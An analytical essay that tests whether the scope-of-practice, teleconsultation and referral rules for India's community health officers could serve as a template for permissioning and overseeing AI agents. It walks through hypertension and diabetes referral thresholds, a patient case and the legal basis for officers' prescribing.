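# Licensing AI agents by scope of practice: what India's community health officer rules can and cannot teach

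## The question and the terms it needs

Community health officers run village-level government primary care clinics in India called health and wellness centres (since renamed Ayushman Arogya Mandir). Each centre serves about 5,000 people. Most officers are nurses who have added a six-month certificate in community health, and each leads a small team that has no doctor. A medical officer, the doctor at the linked primary health centre, supervises the officers and receives their referrals.

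A community health officer may do a good deal alone, but not everything. Suppose a medical officer has diagnosed a woman's hypertension and started her on tablets. *Ayushman Bharat*, the operational guidelines for the centres from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, lets the community health officer give her another month's supply on the doctor's standing orders. But the guidelines assign the treatment of hypertension with complications to a referral site, so the officer has to send those patients on, however familiar the case looks.

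AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools as well as give answers, raise a similar problem. An agent at a chemical plant might answer an engineer's question about a reactor and write the commands that would change its temperature. Somebody has to decide separately, and in advance, whether the agent may send those commands. India has made such decisions for a workforce that staffs clinics across the country. Could its arrangement serve as a template for AI agents, which would take some actions alone, need approval for others and hand the rest to a human?

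### Terms that are easy to confuse

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) begin their review, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, by complaining that inconsistent terminology obscures what these systems can do.

A scope of practice defines which tasks, patients and conditions a provider may handle, and how independently. A licence is permission from a public authority to do what the law otherwise forbids, and the authority can limit, suspend or withdraw it. Licensing involves more than an entrance exam. The World Health Organization's *Health practitioner regulation* lists investigating complaints and enforcing discipline among a regulator's functions, along with standards for education, competence and conduct. A hospital or clinic can narrow a licence through local privileges, so a surgeon may be licensed to perform an operation that a particular hospital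 does not let them perform. Supervision is a continuing relationship in which a more qualified person checks a provider's work, before or after it takes effect.

An AI agent's nearest equivalent to a scope of practice is its set of permissions, the rules that software or an organisation enforces on which actions it may take and under what conditions. Permission is different from capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework for their employer, ExxonMobil, that grades every agent both on what it can do and on how much the company lets it do. The permission scale runs from single tasks on a person's command to independent operation within policies that people set beforehand. An agent's capability limits how much permission it can get, but the company may grant less. It gave one capable data-engineering agent less permission than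 its capability allowed because of the risk, the difficulty of undoing its actions and the organisation's own readiness. A weaker system may get more freedom than a stronger one if its task is narrow enough. Zheng and colleagues point out that employers routinely treat people the same way, since someone who can do a job unaided may still need a signature first.

A prompt instruction to stay within limits is not a permission in this sense, because nothing stops the agent if the instruction fails. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses separate software to enforce the limits. The agent proposes a step, and the harness determines whether it may proceed and when a clinician must intervene. Autonomy becomes "a bounded, revocable permission". Other services also need information about the agent's limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025)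 gives the example of a physician's diagnostic agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a fully capable physician and gives it access to every patient record, and the physician ends up trusting an incomplete recommendation.

Licences also differ from product approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device for particular uses and then permits its sale. A licence authorises a practitioner, and the licensing body continues to monitor the holder's conduct. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but general-purpose models fit that system badly. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) therefore proposes licensing clinical AI instead.

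The last distinction is between asking for a decision and handing over the patient. The National Health Mission's *Induction Training Module for Community Health Officers* gives the example of a skin rash that isn't serious. A trip to the doctor would take up the patient's time, so the officer describes the case to the medical officer remotely, gets a treatment decision and carries it out. This is a teleconsultation, and the patient stays with the officer. In a referral, the patient goes to a more qualified provider, who also takes over responsibility for the decision. Escalation, in which an agent passes a decision to a human or a more authorised system, covers both. An agent that asks a manager to approve one payment and then carries on with its work has done something like a teleconsultation, while one that stops and gives the manager the whole task has made a referral.

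WHO's *High-value referrals* describes referral as what a health professional does when they lack resources or the "power to decide" on a patient's care. An officer can check the rules to find out whether they have the power to start a treatment, but both officers and AI agents have to notice for themselves when they lack the skill for a case.

### The argument in four premises

The case for carrying the Indian arrangement over to AI agents comes down to this:

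1. A bounded scope lets a less trained provider work safely.
2. The provider can tell which cases fall outside that scope.
3. Someone above the provider has the time and skill to take those cases.
4. An AI agent resembles the provider in these respects.

The sections that follow test each premise. The first premise has some initial support. GRAAM's *Mid level health workers in india* (2024) cites a review which concluded that mid-level health workers deliver essential services at a quality comparable to doctors. The reviewers noted that the studies behind this conclusion were of limited quality. The conclusion also covers only essential services, so it can't show that the same workers would be safe providing a wider range.

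The second premise is needed even with a written list of referrals, because somebody has to recognise that a patient fits the list before the rule can apply. This is easy to overlook because a written list makes the sorting look automatic. The officers' list includes high-risk cases, complications and serious or "refractory" illness (illness that resists treatment). The woman who came for her tablets may have developed a complication since the doctor last saw her. If so, she belongs in the same category as the second patient, and only the officer is in a position to notice.

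The third premise concerns the doctor. Even a provider who refers perfectly can't make up for a doctor who is too busy to respond. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, on nurse staffing and agentic AI, argues that oversight needs someone with both the time and the standing to exercise it. Some scholars doubt that clinicians can provide this oversight for AI at all. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation and use it safely.

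Even if the other three premises hold throughout rural India, they imply nothing about software without the fourth. Evidence on the fourth premise is hard to get, even from direct comparison. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared a diagnostic AI under physicians' oversight with two control groups, one of primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The test was a text-based simulation, with a workflow that the researchers had designed around the AI and that was unfamiliar to the clinicians. This may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage, so the researchers advise caution in interpreting any difference between their performance and the AI's.

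### The nearest published comparison

Searches of the web, preprints and the medical literature found no proposal to use the Indian rules as a model for AI, but they did find related ideas. *Task-sharing with artificial intelligence* (Lamanna, 2021) reverses the roles, with a design for African emergency units in which AI guides and supervises lay workers. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) compares an agent to an apprentice whose authority over a skill grows only when it has shown competence and a human agrees. *AI-PACE* (2026) reports a proposal by Gin and colleagues to assess AI tools with a framework that medical educators use to decide which tasks they can entrust to a trainee.

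The closest match is with US nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who can diagnose, treat and prescribe. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, start from a weakness in how regulators monitor medical devices after they reach the market. The FDA estimates that only 0.5 per cent of device incidents are reported. When an AI product treats patients without a clinician, the patients are its users, and they can't judge its performance as a physician could. This kind of monitoring also responds to harm that has already happened. Morrell and colleagues would keep device regulation but add a physician, and treat the product as a "physician extender", the category that already includes nurse practitioners.

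US states regulate nurse practitioners in three broad ways. In full practice states, they work without physician oversight, though the state nursing board still regulates them. In reduced practice states, they work under a written agreement with a physician, on roughly equal terms. In restricted practice states, they rank below a physician who delegates authority to them. Morrell and colleagues took one state of each kind and wrote matching rules for AI, in which the FDA assigns each product a level when reviewing it. They suggest that the seriousness of the condition could set a minimum level.

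| Nurse practitioner regime | Model for the AI product | Physician's part | Conditions, as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full practice (Massachusetts) | Independent | No oversight | Non-serious |
| Reduced practice (Arkansas) | Collaborative protocol | Chooses the product's functions and how much to review | Serious |
| Restricted practice (Florida) | Supervisory protocol | Reviews every decision before it takes effect | Critical |

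They would treat better evidence for a product as a reason for less oversight and unrepresentative training data as a reason for more, but they leave open how the FDA should weigh the two.

The collaborative model is the most interesting of the three because it lets the scope vary from place to place. A physician writes a protocol that lists which of the product's functions are "toggled on/off" at that practice, much as a hospital grants local privileges. If a product diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child, whereas a supervisory protocol would require the physician to review every prescription beforehand. A physician might also let a product treat basic hypertension on its own but get more involved with patients who have recently had a heart attack. The overseeing physician must work at the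 practice, specialise in the relevant field and have training in oversight of the product. States and hospitals could add to the FDA's restrictions but not loosen them. If complaints arose, a regulator, perhaps the state medical board, could revoke the protocol and even the physician's authority to enter into another.

In support of this, Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review in which full practice rules for nurse practitioners increased access to care, especially in rural and underserved areas, without a loss of quality. They expect similar gains from AI. But the American Medical Association, among others, opposes independent practice for nurse practitioners on safety grounds, so the policy is disputed even for humans. The evidence also comes from nurses who trained for years, and is of little help in judging how much independence software could safely have.

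The proposal differs from the Indian arrangement in ways that bear on the four premises. The product still goes through device review instead of being licensed, and the medical board can withdraw only the physician's protocol. More importantly, the physician does most of the sorting of cases. Reviewing every tenth prescription may catch a pattern of errors, and reviewing every child's prescription covers a group the physician worried about in advance, but no rule in the framework requires the product to recognise when a case is beyond it and stop, as an Indian officer must. The proposal therefore hardly relies on the second premise, which the Indian rules depend on every day.

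Morrell and colleagues state the third premise as a prediction that most, if not all, products will operate where a physician is available to oversee them. India, by contrast, posts officers to villages because doctors are scarce there. On the fourth premise, they note one large difference, which is that a nurse practitioner treats one patient at a time while software can treat many in many places at once. They count this as a benefit, and it does help access, but it also adds to the physician's work. They acknowledge that only by letting physicians consider their own capacity when writing a protocol. A physician who checks every tenth prescription has ten to read each day if the product writes a hundred, and a thousand if it writes ten thousand.

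## What a community health officer treats, discusses and refers

Indian officers sort cases patient by patient, using government documents that don't always agree. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare published the operational guidelines for the centres in 2018, and the National Health Mission later issued its induction module for new officers. Most of the readings at which officers send a patient to a doctor are in the ministry's *Supplementary Module for Community Health Officers*, which covers non-communicable diseases (long-term illnesses such as hypertension, diabetes and cancer).

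### The officers and the doctors above them

The 2018 guidelines admit nurses, graduates in community health and practitioners of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Nurses and Ayurveda practitioners take the six-month certificate through the Indira Gandhi National Open University or a state university, while a degree in community health is enough by itself. Once in post, officers should get five to seven days of extra training a year, plus three days on telehealth and the centre's software. *Competency-Based Training Manual for In-service Community Health Officer at HWC in India* (Chandy, Kanchana and colleagues, 2025) provides a technical guide for officers already at work.

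Six months is not long for work this broad, which the guidelines divide into 12 service packages: pregnancy and childbirth; newborns and infants; children and adolescents; family planning and reproductive health; the national programmes against diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria; common infections and minor ailments; non-communicable diseases; eye, ear, nose and throat problems; dental care; care of the elderly and the dying; emergencies; and mental health.

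The officer also manages a small team. One or two multipurpose workers handle immunisation, antenatal care and outreach. Community health workers called ASHAs, one for every 1,000 people, spend much of their time on home visits. In the induction module's sample timetable, the officer spends Fridays at screening camps, schools and meetings while a multipurpose worker sees the outpatients.

A primary health centre serves about 30,000 people, so roughly six village centres share one. In hilly areas, the norms are 20,000 people for a primary health centre and 3,000 for a village centre, so nearly seven share one. The 2018 guidelines list two medical officers for each primary health centre, so on paper each doctor has about three community health officers to look after. The next levels up are the community health centre, a larger facility with some specialists, and the district hospital.

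Besides seeing their own patients, the medical officers take the cases that community health officers refer, answer teleconsultations, write treatment plans with follow-up instructions, keep the village centres stocked and visit each one every month. They also score each team's performance monthly, and the score affects pay, so a community health officer who needs help has to ask the person who scores their team. The guidelines budget 40,000 rupees a month for a community health officer on contract, of which 15,000 depends on performance.

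Hypertension alone could take up much of the doctors' time. WHO's *Managing Hypertension at Health and Wellness Centres and Sub-centres*, a leaflet for health workers, estimates that about 500 adults in a population of 5,000 have high blood pressure. Six centres would have 3,000. If all of them were on treatment and came for the monthly check, and one in ten had a high reading (a figure chosen only for illustration), the two doctors would hear about 300 people a month. Most people with high blood pressure don't know they have it, so the load should grow as screening improves.

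### What stays at the centre

For each package, the 2018 guidelines set out what happens in the village, at the centre and at the referral site. Much of the centre's work is ordinary outpatient care that needs no doctor. The officer and team treat common fevers, colds, diarrhoea, scabies, joint pain, conjunctivitis, ear infections and mouth ulcers. They also stitch shallow wounds, give first aid, do antenatal checks and provide contraception. The centre's medicine list includes painkillers, antimalarials and several antibiotics. The ministry wants the teams to "resolve more and refer less", which saves patients the journey and keeps simple cases out of crowded hospitals.

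Many of these entries include a condition such as "with referral as needed". The ministry left the criteria for referral to separate treatment guidelines. In 2018 it already had guidelines for maternal and child health, communicable diseases and the five most common non-communicable diseases, but task forces were still writing others. Precise referral thresholds are therefore easier to find for hypertension than, for example, for falls in elderly patients.

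The skin rash that the officer resolved by teleconsultation shows how loose the sorting can be. The same induction module's table of services lists managing common skin conditions, including rashes, as work for the centre. Both can be right, because an officer who recognises the rash treats it and one who doesn't calls the doctor. The boundary then depends on what the particular officer knows, so no list of conditions could set it in advance.

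For chronic illness, the officer works from a doctor's plan. The guidelines apply this to hypertension, diabetes, epilepsy, chronic lung disease, mental disorders and palliative care. A doctor confirms the diagnosis and starts treatment. The officer then orders up to three months' supply of medicines per patient and hands them out monthly. Patients who can travel should collect their tablets in person, because the visit also lets the officer notice changes in their condition.

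Elsewhere, though, the same guidelines are less strict about who starts treatment. They list the officer's roles as including starting treatment for chronic conditions on the basis of standard treatment guidelines "or" a doctor's plan. Read literally, this would let an officer start a patient on tablets without a doctor. The guidelines also have the doctor "preferably" starting treatment for chronic conditions, but the induction module omits that word. For blood pressure and diabetes, the supplementary module is explicit that officers cannot prescribe the medicines and may only stock and dispense what the medical officer has prescribed. The next section covers what the law permits.

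### Asking the doctor and sending the patient

The induction module gives officers three uses for teleconsultation:

- to confirm with the medical officer that a patient should continue treatment, especially at the first follow-up after starting tablets for diabetes or hypertension;
- to get a treatment decision on a condition that isn't serious, such as the rash;
- to get advice on first aid or on stabilising a patient before referral, when a delay could do harm.

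In the last case the officer asks for a decision and hands over the patient as well. None of the three cases quite covers a patient who might be seriously ill but whose condition the officer can't identify. The supplementary module partly fills this gap for people with high blood pressure. If the pulse is irregular, the officer contacts the medical officer and they discuss whether the patient needs immediate referral. If readings from the two arms differ by more than 10 mmHg, the officer also calls, and they work out possible causes and a plan. These rules are useful because the officer can act on a finding, such as a difference between the arms, without understanding it.

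Referral has a longer list. The induction module names these groups:

- high-risk cases, complications, medical emergencies and trauma;
- people who screen positive for a non-communicable disease or a chronic infection and need a confirmed diagnosis and a treatment plan;
- serious or refractory cases of common infections and acute illness;
- women who need a safe abortion, and couples who choose sterilisation or injectable contraceptives;
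- children who need assessment for birth defects, diseases, disabilities or developmental delays, and people who need treatment for addiction;
- people who need rehabilitation, such as physiotherapy or crutches;
- patients who need hospital care under the government's insurance scheme.

The module presents these as a few examples, so the list isn't complete. The reasons for referral also vary widely. An officer refers a patient with a complication because the case may be too hard for the officer to treat, but refers a patient who needs crutches because somebody else supplies them. Only the first kind of referral depends much on clinical judgement. Unless a treatment guideline defines "high-risk" and "serious", the officer has to rely entirely on judgement to decide which cases they cover.

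The officer must also decide where to refer the patient. Under the 2018 guidelines, a simple acute illness should go no further than the primary health centre, but a high-risk pregnancy, a sick newborn or a serious mental illness may go straight to the district hospital. The officer writes down the reason for referral and the care given so far, checks that the right specialist is available, tells the receiving staff, arranges transport, and stays involved after the referral.

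Under the guidelines, the medical officer or specialist who sees the patient writes or changes the treatment plan, gives the patient instructions and must send the community health officer a note about any change. Specialists must also tell the medical officer whether the treatment was adequate and whether the patient needs a further referral. The health system should then stock the prescribed medicine at the patient's own centre. These steps matter because the community health officer takes over the follow-up and, without the note, could keep refilling a prescription that the specialist had stopped.

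### The readings that send a patient up

A blood pressure reading has two numbers, the pressure when the heart beats (systolic) and the lower pressure between beats (diastolic). The supplementary module takes its stages from the ministry's 2016 hypertension guidelines:

| Reading (mmHg) | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| 120–139 over 80–89 | Advises on diet, exercise, tobacco and alcohol, and checks again in one to two months |
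| 140–159 over 90–99 | Gives the same advice, checks again within a month, and refers to the medical officer if the pressure is still high after one to two months |
| 160–179 over 100–109 | Gives the same advice, checks again in one to two weeks, and refers to the medical officer for assessment and treatment |
| Above 180 over above 110 | Measures again in both arms after 15 to 20 minutes, looks for signs of organ damage, and refers at once |

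A diagnosis normally takes two high blood pressure readings on separate visits, one to four weeks apart. The exception is the highest stage, where the officer looks for confusion, breathlessness, chest pain, weakness in a limb, reduced urine, swelling, disturbed vision or seizures. Any of these would make it an emergency, but the officer calls the doctor and sends the patient by ambulance even if there are none.

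The module warns against rushing to bring the blood pressure down, though an eager officer might want to give a tablet first. A sudden drop can cut the blood supply to the brain, heart and kidneys and make the patient worse. The officer's limit in this case therefore reflects the danger of the obvious treatment as well as rank. Somebody with six months' training may not know of that danger without the rule.

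The table does not cover every reading. A reading of 190 over 100 has a systolic figure from the last row and a diastolic figure from the row above, and the module defines the last stage as both numbers being over the limit. An experienced nurse would surely go by the worse number. The module also defines hypertension as at least 140 *and* at least 90, while the WHO leaflet uses *or*. The module has a name for a high systolic figure with a normal diastolic one, but its follow-up table has no row for it.

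A different rule applies to patients already on treatment, whose target is a blood pressure below 140 over 90. If the patient meets the target, takes the tablets and has no new symptoms, the officer continues the same treatment. If the pressure is high, under the supplementary module the officer first looks for a reason. The reading may be wrong, so the officer repeats it after 10 to 20 minutes. If the patient has been skipping tablets, the officer counsels them, tells the medical officer and continues the same prescription. The officer asks the doctor what to do only if the patient takes the tablets properly and still has a high reading.

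The WHO leaflet is simpler and stricter. If a patient's blood pressure is below 140 over 90, the health worker refills one month's tablets. If it is 140 over 90 or higher, or the patient has other symptoms, the health worker refers the patient to the medical officer. The leaflet is for multipurpose workers and auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have less clinical training than community health officers, so a tighter limit makes sense. But they also see the outpatients on Fridays in the sample timetable. A patient with a slightly high reading might therefore get a conversation about missed tablets on a Monday but be sent to the primary health centre on a Friday.

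The two documents also differ on new patients. Under the module, people with lower-stage high blood pressure who have no heart disease and a low risk of it try diet and exercise for a month or two before taking any drugs. According to the leaflet, almost everyone with high blood pressure needs medication and lifestyle changes usually aren't enough, so anyone with a high reading should see the medical officer.

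For diabetes, the supplementary module uses these diagnostic thresholds:

- a fasting blood sugar of at least 126 mg/dl;
- at least 200 mg/dl two hours after a meal;
- at least 200 mg/dl at any time, in somebody with symptoms such as thirst and frequent urination;
- an HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over two to three months, of at least 6.5 per cent.

When a reading is in the diabetic range, the medical officer, not the community health officer, starts treatment. The community health officer finishes the tests and records them. People with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin for life, should be followed up at a larger facility where a doctor can adjust the dose. The community health officer keeps a record of them and arranges home visits to check for complications and problems with the injections.

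The module is undated but uses a name for the national programme that the government dropped in 2023. Some of its instructions may have changed, because the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *National Programme for Prevention and Control of Non-Communicable Diseases* (2023) sets operational guidelines for the period up to 2030. The main thresholds for diagnosing diabetes are unchanged. Vikaspedia's *National Programme for Non Communicable Diseases Training Module for Program Managers*, a guide to the renamed programme, gives the same figures for fasting sugar, the two-hour glucose test and HbA1c.

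### When a patient has more than one condition

The supplementary module covers particular combinations of conditions, and there seems to be no general rule that officers must refer every patient with a second condition to the doctor. The most common combination is hypertension with diabetes. Officers must check blood pressure at every visit from a person with diabetes and screen people with hypertension for diabetes once or twice a year. When a patient has both, the medical officer draws up the treatment plan and chooses the drugs, doses and schedule. The community health officer then continues the plan as usual. If the patient also has heart or kidney disease, the community health officer asks for help whenever blood pressure or blood sugar is poorly controlled.

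Where a patient with diabetes is referred depends on the complication. If the community health officer finds protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage, when diabetes is diagnosed, the medical officer investigates further and treats both diseases. Blurred vision needs early evaluation by the medical officer. A patient who may be losing feeling in the feet goes to the primary or community health centre for a nerve test. A patient with a foot ulcer that won't heal has to go to a hospital with surgeons, and one with a heart attack or stroke has to go to a district hospital or medical college.

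Some of the module's rules change what the officer may do about one illness when the patient also has another. An officer can normally treat a simple skin infection alone. If the patient has diabetes, an infection can turn serious unnoticed, so the officer should get the medical officer's help to confirm it and choose the antibiotic. If a person with diabetes has had a cough for even one week, the officer should suspect tuberculosis and send sputum for testing. The infection or cough may look the same as anyone else's, so the officer needs the patient's record to know that it belongs in another category.

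The module warns officers never to give ibuprofen or diclofenac to patients with kidney disease, because the drugs can worsen the damage. Yet diclofenac is on the 2018 guidelines' list of essential medicines for the village centre, and officers can treat joint pain by themselves. Each rule is sensible, but an officer who gives diclofenac for a sore knee and overlooks the patient's kidney disease could do harm while staying within the list of permitted conditions.

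A list of combinations covers only those that somebody thought of. For example, a man may have epilepsy and chronic lung disease, both stable on a doctor's prescriptions. The 2018 guidelines let the officer continue treatment for each, so presumably the officer refills both prescriptions. The officer must decide whether having both conditions should prompt a call.

### One patient over three visits

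Suppose the woman with hypertension who came for her tablets takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day. At her first visit her blood pressure is 132 over 84, she hasn't missed a dose and she feels well. Under both the supplementary module and the WHO leaflet, she should go home with another month's supply. If this is her first follow-up since the doctor started her on the tablets, the induction module suggests a quick teleconsultation to confirm this.

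Some months later the reading is 152 over 94. The officer lets her rest, measures again and gets the same result. She is still taking her tablets every day. At this point the instructions diverge:

- The supplementary module's written advice is to discuss her with the medical officer, and to refer her if that seems necessary or the doctor suggests it.
- The flowchart in the same module has the officer inform the doctor, continue the tablets for now and refer her.
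- Under the WHO leaflet, she goes to the doctor without any discussion.

The difference could cost her a day's wages. It could also matter medically, though at this level a short delay is unlikely to be dangerous. The officer is not allowed to raise the dose, even though the module lists the maximum for amlodipine, 10 mg a day. The officer can therefore see that the patient has room for more and may well guess what the doctor will do.

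The doctor adjusts her treatment and she returns to the village centre. At her next diabetes screening, she says she is always thirsty. Her random blood sugar is 230 mg/dl, and a dipstick finds protein in her urine. The officer now has three reasons to refer her back to the doctor. She meets the threshold for diabetes, which only the doctor may start treating. She has two chronic diseases, so the doctor has to write a joint plan. The protein also suggests kidney damage, perhaps from the diabetes or from years of high blood pressure, since the module lists it as a warning sign in both diseases.

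The officer can be confident that the patient needs a doctor but has less guidance on how soon she should go and what to do about her amlodipine, which is running out. The module requires immediate referral for a pressure above 180 over 110 but sets no deadline for protein in the urine, so the officer must judge whether she should go today or wait for the doctor's next convenient clinic. The instruction to continue the same treatment comes from the flowchart for a high blood pressure reading, which isn't quite her situation any more. A phone call would settle both points. Strictly, though, her case isn't among the induction module's uses for teleconsultation, because it isn't trivial, she needs no first aid and the officer isn't confirming an existing treatment.

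The doctor at the primary health centre has tests that the officer lacks. One is creatinine, a blood test of kidney function that helps determine whether the patient can safely take metformin, the usual first drug for diabetes. The doctor might also change her blood pressure tablets, since enalapril is the module's preferred drug for people with both diseases. She then returns to the officer with a new plan and, if the system works, a note from the doctor. Under the module, the doctor decides how often she should go back to the primary health centre. Most patients can stay with the village centre, but some with complicated disease need occasional monitoring at a higher-level centre.

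A month later her knee hurts. Joint pain is within the officer's scope, and the officer has diclofenac in stock. Nothing in the complaint itself would prompt a referral. She may get the wrong painkiller if the doctor's note never arrived, if nobody entered it in her record or if the officer didn't check.

### How the boundary moves

The ministry acknowledges in its 2018 guidelines that a clear demarcation of services between the community, the village centre and the larger centres "is difficult", and it calls primary care services a "shifting goal post". It hopes that new diagnostic tools will bring more services close to people's homes. It also warns that poor service at the village centre would push patients into costlier hospitals or private care. A cautious rule therefore isn't automatically a good one, because referring too many patients has drawbacks too.

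Under the guidelines, the range of services at a centre depends on whether it has staff with the right skills, whether the district can support them, and whether the state can keep medicines and tests in stock. Only the first condition concerns the officer's competence, so even an excellent officer who has no doctor to call, or no reliable supply of tablets, should offer fewer services. States can also add services to deal with local diseases.

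Two officers with the same certificate may have different scopes, and either scope can change while the officer stays in the same job. The guidelines allow normal deliveries only at designated centres, where the officer or a multipurpose worker has trained as a skilled birth attendant. An officer at any other centre refers the mother, even if the birth looks straightforward. The 2018 guidelines also let village centres provide injectable contraceptives in certain districts, but the later induction module lists couples who want them among those to refer.

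## The legal basis of the officer's authority

A community health officer who hands a patient another month's blood pressure tablets acts on the authority of the doctor who prescribed them. The officer's authority to run a screening camp comes from the health department, which made the camp part of the job. Indian law also provides for a licence that would let a mid-level provider prescribe some medicines independently, but apparently nobody holds one yet.

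### Three sources of authority

Most officers hold a nurse's registration, a personal licence that stays with them from one job to the next. It covers nursing but doesn't give them the right to prescribe. According to WHO's policy brief *Enabling prescription by mid-level health workers in India* (2021), only medical practitioners, a group that includes dentists and vets, can prescribe medicines in India. The officers' six-month certificate doesn't change this, because a qualification gives no right to practise medicine until the law recognises that right.

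Delegation is narrower, because a doctor's prescription or standing order authorises the officer to give a particular treatment, and the authority ends when the doctor changes the plan. An employer's instruction is broader. The state health department can ask for anything from home visits to record-keeping, but it can't authorise what the law reserves for doctors.

| What the officer does | Source of authority |
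|---|---|
| Nursing care, such as dressing a wound | Personal licence as a nurse, plus the employer's instruction |
| Screening, referring patients, keeping records, managing the team | Employer's instruction |
| Refilling tablets for a chronic illness | Delegation, under a doctor's standing orders |
| Giving a medicine after a teleconsultation | Delegation, under that doctor's prescription |
| Giving a few simple medicines without a doctor | Employer's instruction, within a short list in the drug rules |
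| Giving other medicines for a minor illness without a doctor | Employer's instruction, with no clear legal cover |
| Starting drugs for hypertension or diabetes without a doctor | None |

The doubtful cases are in the ordinary outpatient work that the ministry most wants officers to do. The WHO brief points out that the 2018 operational guidelines clearly put chronic disease under doctors' standing orders but are less clear about other illnesses. They let officers give medicines from a very limited list in the drug rules (item 23 of Schedule K), which also covers multipurpose workers and community health volunteers, who have much less training. Yet the guidelines call for 91 medicines at the centres, including amoxicillin and ciprofloxacin. An officer who gives an antibiotic for an ear infection without calling a doctor is probably following the programme, but may have no legal authority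 to give the drug.

The law also settles whether officers may start treatment for a chronic illness, which the operational guidelines left unclear. An officer who started a patient on amlodipine without a doctor would be prescribing, which officers have no right to do.

### Section 32 and its missing regulations

Parliament created a possible solution in August 2019, a year after the operational guidelines came out. The National Medical Commission Act set up a new medical regulator, and section 32 lets it license a "Community Health Provider". This is a category of licence holder, while the similarly named "community health officer" is a government post.

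The section is short. As reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 32 in National Medical Commission Act, 2019* (2019), its provisions are:

- The Commission may grant a limited licence to practise medicine at mid-level to people "connected with modern scientific medical profession" who meet criteria in regulations.
- The number of these licences may not exceed one-third of the number of registered doctors.
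- Regulations determine how far the holders may practise, in what circumstances and for how long.
- Holders may prescribe specified medicines independently, but only in primary and preventive care. In other care they may prescribe only under a registered doctor's supervision.

The first provision probably covers nurses but seems unlikely to cover officers who trained in Ayurveda. The cap is loose, since licensing one officer for each of the 150,000 health and wellness centres the government planned would require only 450,000 registered doctors nationwide. Because the cap is national, it also wouldn't stop a district with hardly any doctors from having many licence holders.

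Nearly everything else depends on the regulations. In a November 2019 reply, reported in Medical Dialogues' *Health minister confirms presence of mid level healthcare practitioners*, the health minister said the Commission would use them to specify the qualifying criteria and the extent of practice. In 2021 the WHO brief described them as not yet finalised. Searches in late 2026 found none issued since. This isn't proof that none exist, but regulations on a subject that had already caused a national strike would be hard to miss. Without regulations, the Commission has no criteria for licensing anyone, so officers almost certainly hold no section 32 licences.

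*Centre proposes new registration framework to strengthen allied and healthcare professions* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026) describes more recent draft rules for registering physiotherapists, dietitians and others, but these come under a different Act, so they don't fill the gap.

Before section 32 became law, doctors objected that licensing people without a medical degree would encourage quackery (PTI, *Health ministry seeks to allay fears on NMC Bill clause*, 2019). The Indian Medical Association called it "legalized quackery", and doctors held a nationwide strike after the law passed. The health ministry replied that the licence was limited to primary and preventive care, and that countries such as Thailand and the United Kingdom had similar providers. Supporters can also point to India's shortage of doctors. On average, one government doctor serves more than 11,000 people, against a WHO norm of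 one per 1,000.

The charge of "quackery" has a serious argument behind it. In the state of Chhattisgarh, doctors and other experts told researchers they doubted that six months of training could prepare a nurse or an Ayurveda graduate for the role. One concern was that even refilling diabetes tablets takes clinical judgement. The certificate course includes only 18 days of clinical internship. But these are reasons for longer training, and the WHO brief accordingly recommends a degree course. It still favours some independent prescribing, because supervision is hard to arrange where there are no doctors.

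### What the telemedicine guidelines let officers do

Since officers can't prescribe, a patient at the village centre needs a teleconsultation to get a new prescription without travelling. The legal status of teleconsultation was uncertain for years because India had no law or guidelines on telemedicine, and a 2018 Bombay High Court judgment had raised doubts about whether doctors could practise it. The Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020) settled the question. They are an appendix to the regulations on doctors' professional conduct, so they have more legal force than a training module. For example, a doctor who prescribes remotely without at least a provisional diagnosis commits professional misconduct.

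The guidelines define a health worker as a nurse, mid-level practitioner or anyone else the authorities designate. The health worker sees the patient first and decides whether to call a doctor. If a call is needed, the worker explains what a remote consultation can and can't do, gets the patient's consent and describes the problem to the doctor in detail.

From then on the doctor makes the decisions. The doctor confirms the patient's identity and consent, judges whether the information is adequate, and can pause the consultation to wait for a test. If a physical examination is critical, the doctor should not go ahead until somebody has arranged one. The doctor may end the consultation at any point and ask to see the patient in person. Afterwards the health worker supplies the prescribed medicine, reinforces the doctor's advice and records what happened. In an emergency, the worker gives first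 aid as the doctor advises and arranges the referral.

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Guidelines for Tele-medicine Services in Ayushman Bharat-Health and Wellness Centres (HWCs)* divide the work in the same way. The officer starts the call on eSanjeevani, a government platform. A doctor at the primary health centre or a regional hub sends back an electronic prescription, and the officer dispenses the medicine.

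What the doctor may prescribe remotely depends on the drug and the type of consultation:

| List | When the doctor may prescribe from it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| O | Any consultation, by video, phone or text | Paracetamol, oral rehydration salts |
| A | A first consultation by video, or a refill at follow-up | Skin ointments and eye drops; refills of enalapril or metformin |
| B | Follow-up only, to add a drug to existing treatment | A diuretic for a patient already taking atenolol |
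| Prohibited | Never | Morphine, codeine |

A consultation counts as follow-up only if the same doctor saw the patient in person for the same condition within the past six months. If the doctor doesn't remember the case, the consultation counts as a first one. A drug's list therefore depends on how well the doctor knows the patient as well as how dangerous the drug is. Enalapril is on List A when a doctor renews it, but the guidelines also give it as an example for List B, when a doctor adds it to another blood pressure drug.

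The woman on amlodipine had a blood pressure of 152 over 94, up from before. If her doctor examined her four months ago, the doctor can add enalapril over the phone. If the examination was seven months ago, the call counts as a first consultation, and the doctor would probably have to see her in person. The high blood sugar found later is a new condition. Metformin is listed only as a refill or as a drug to which the doctor adds another, so she would need a visit before starting it, even if the same doctor saw her last week about her blood pressure.

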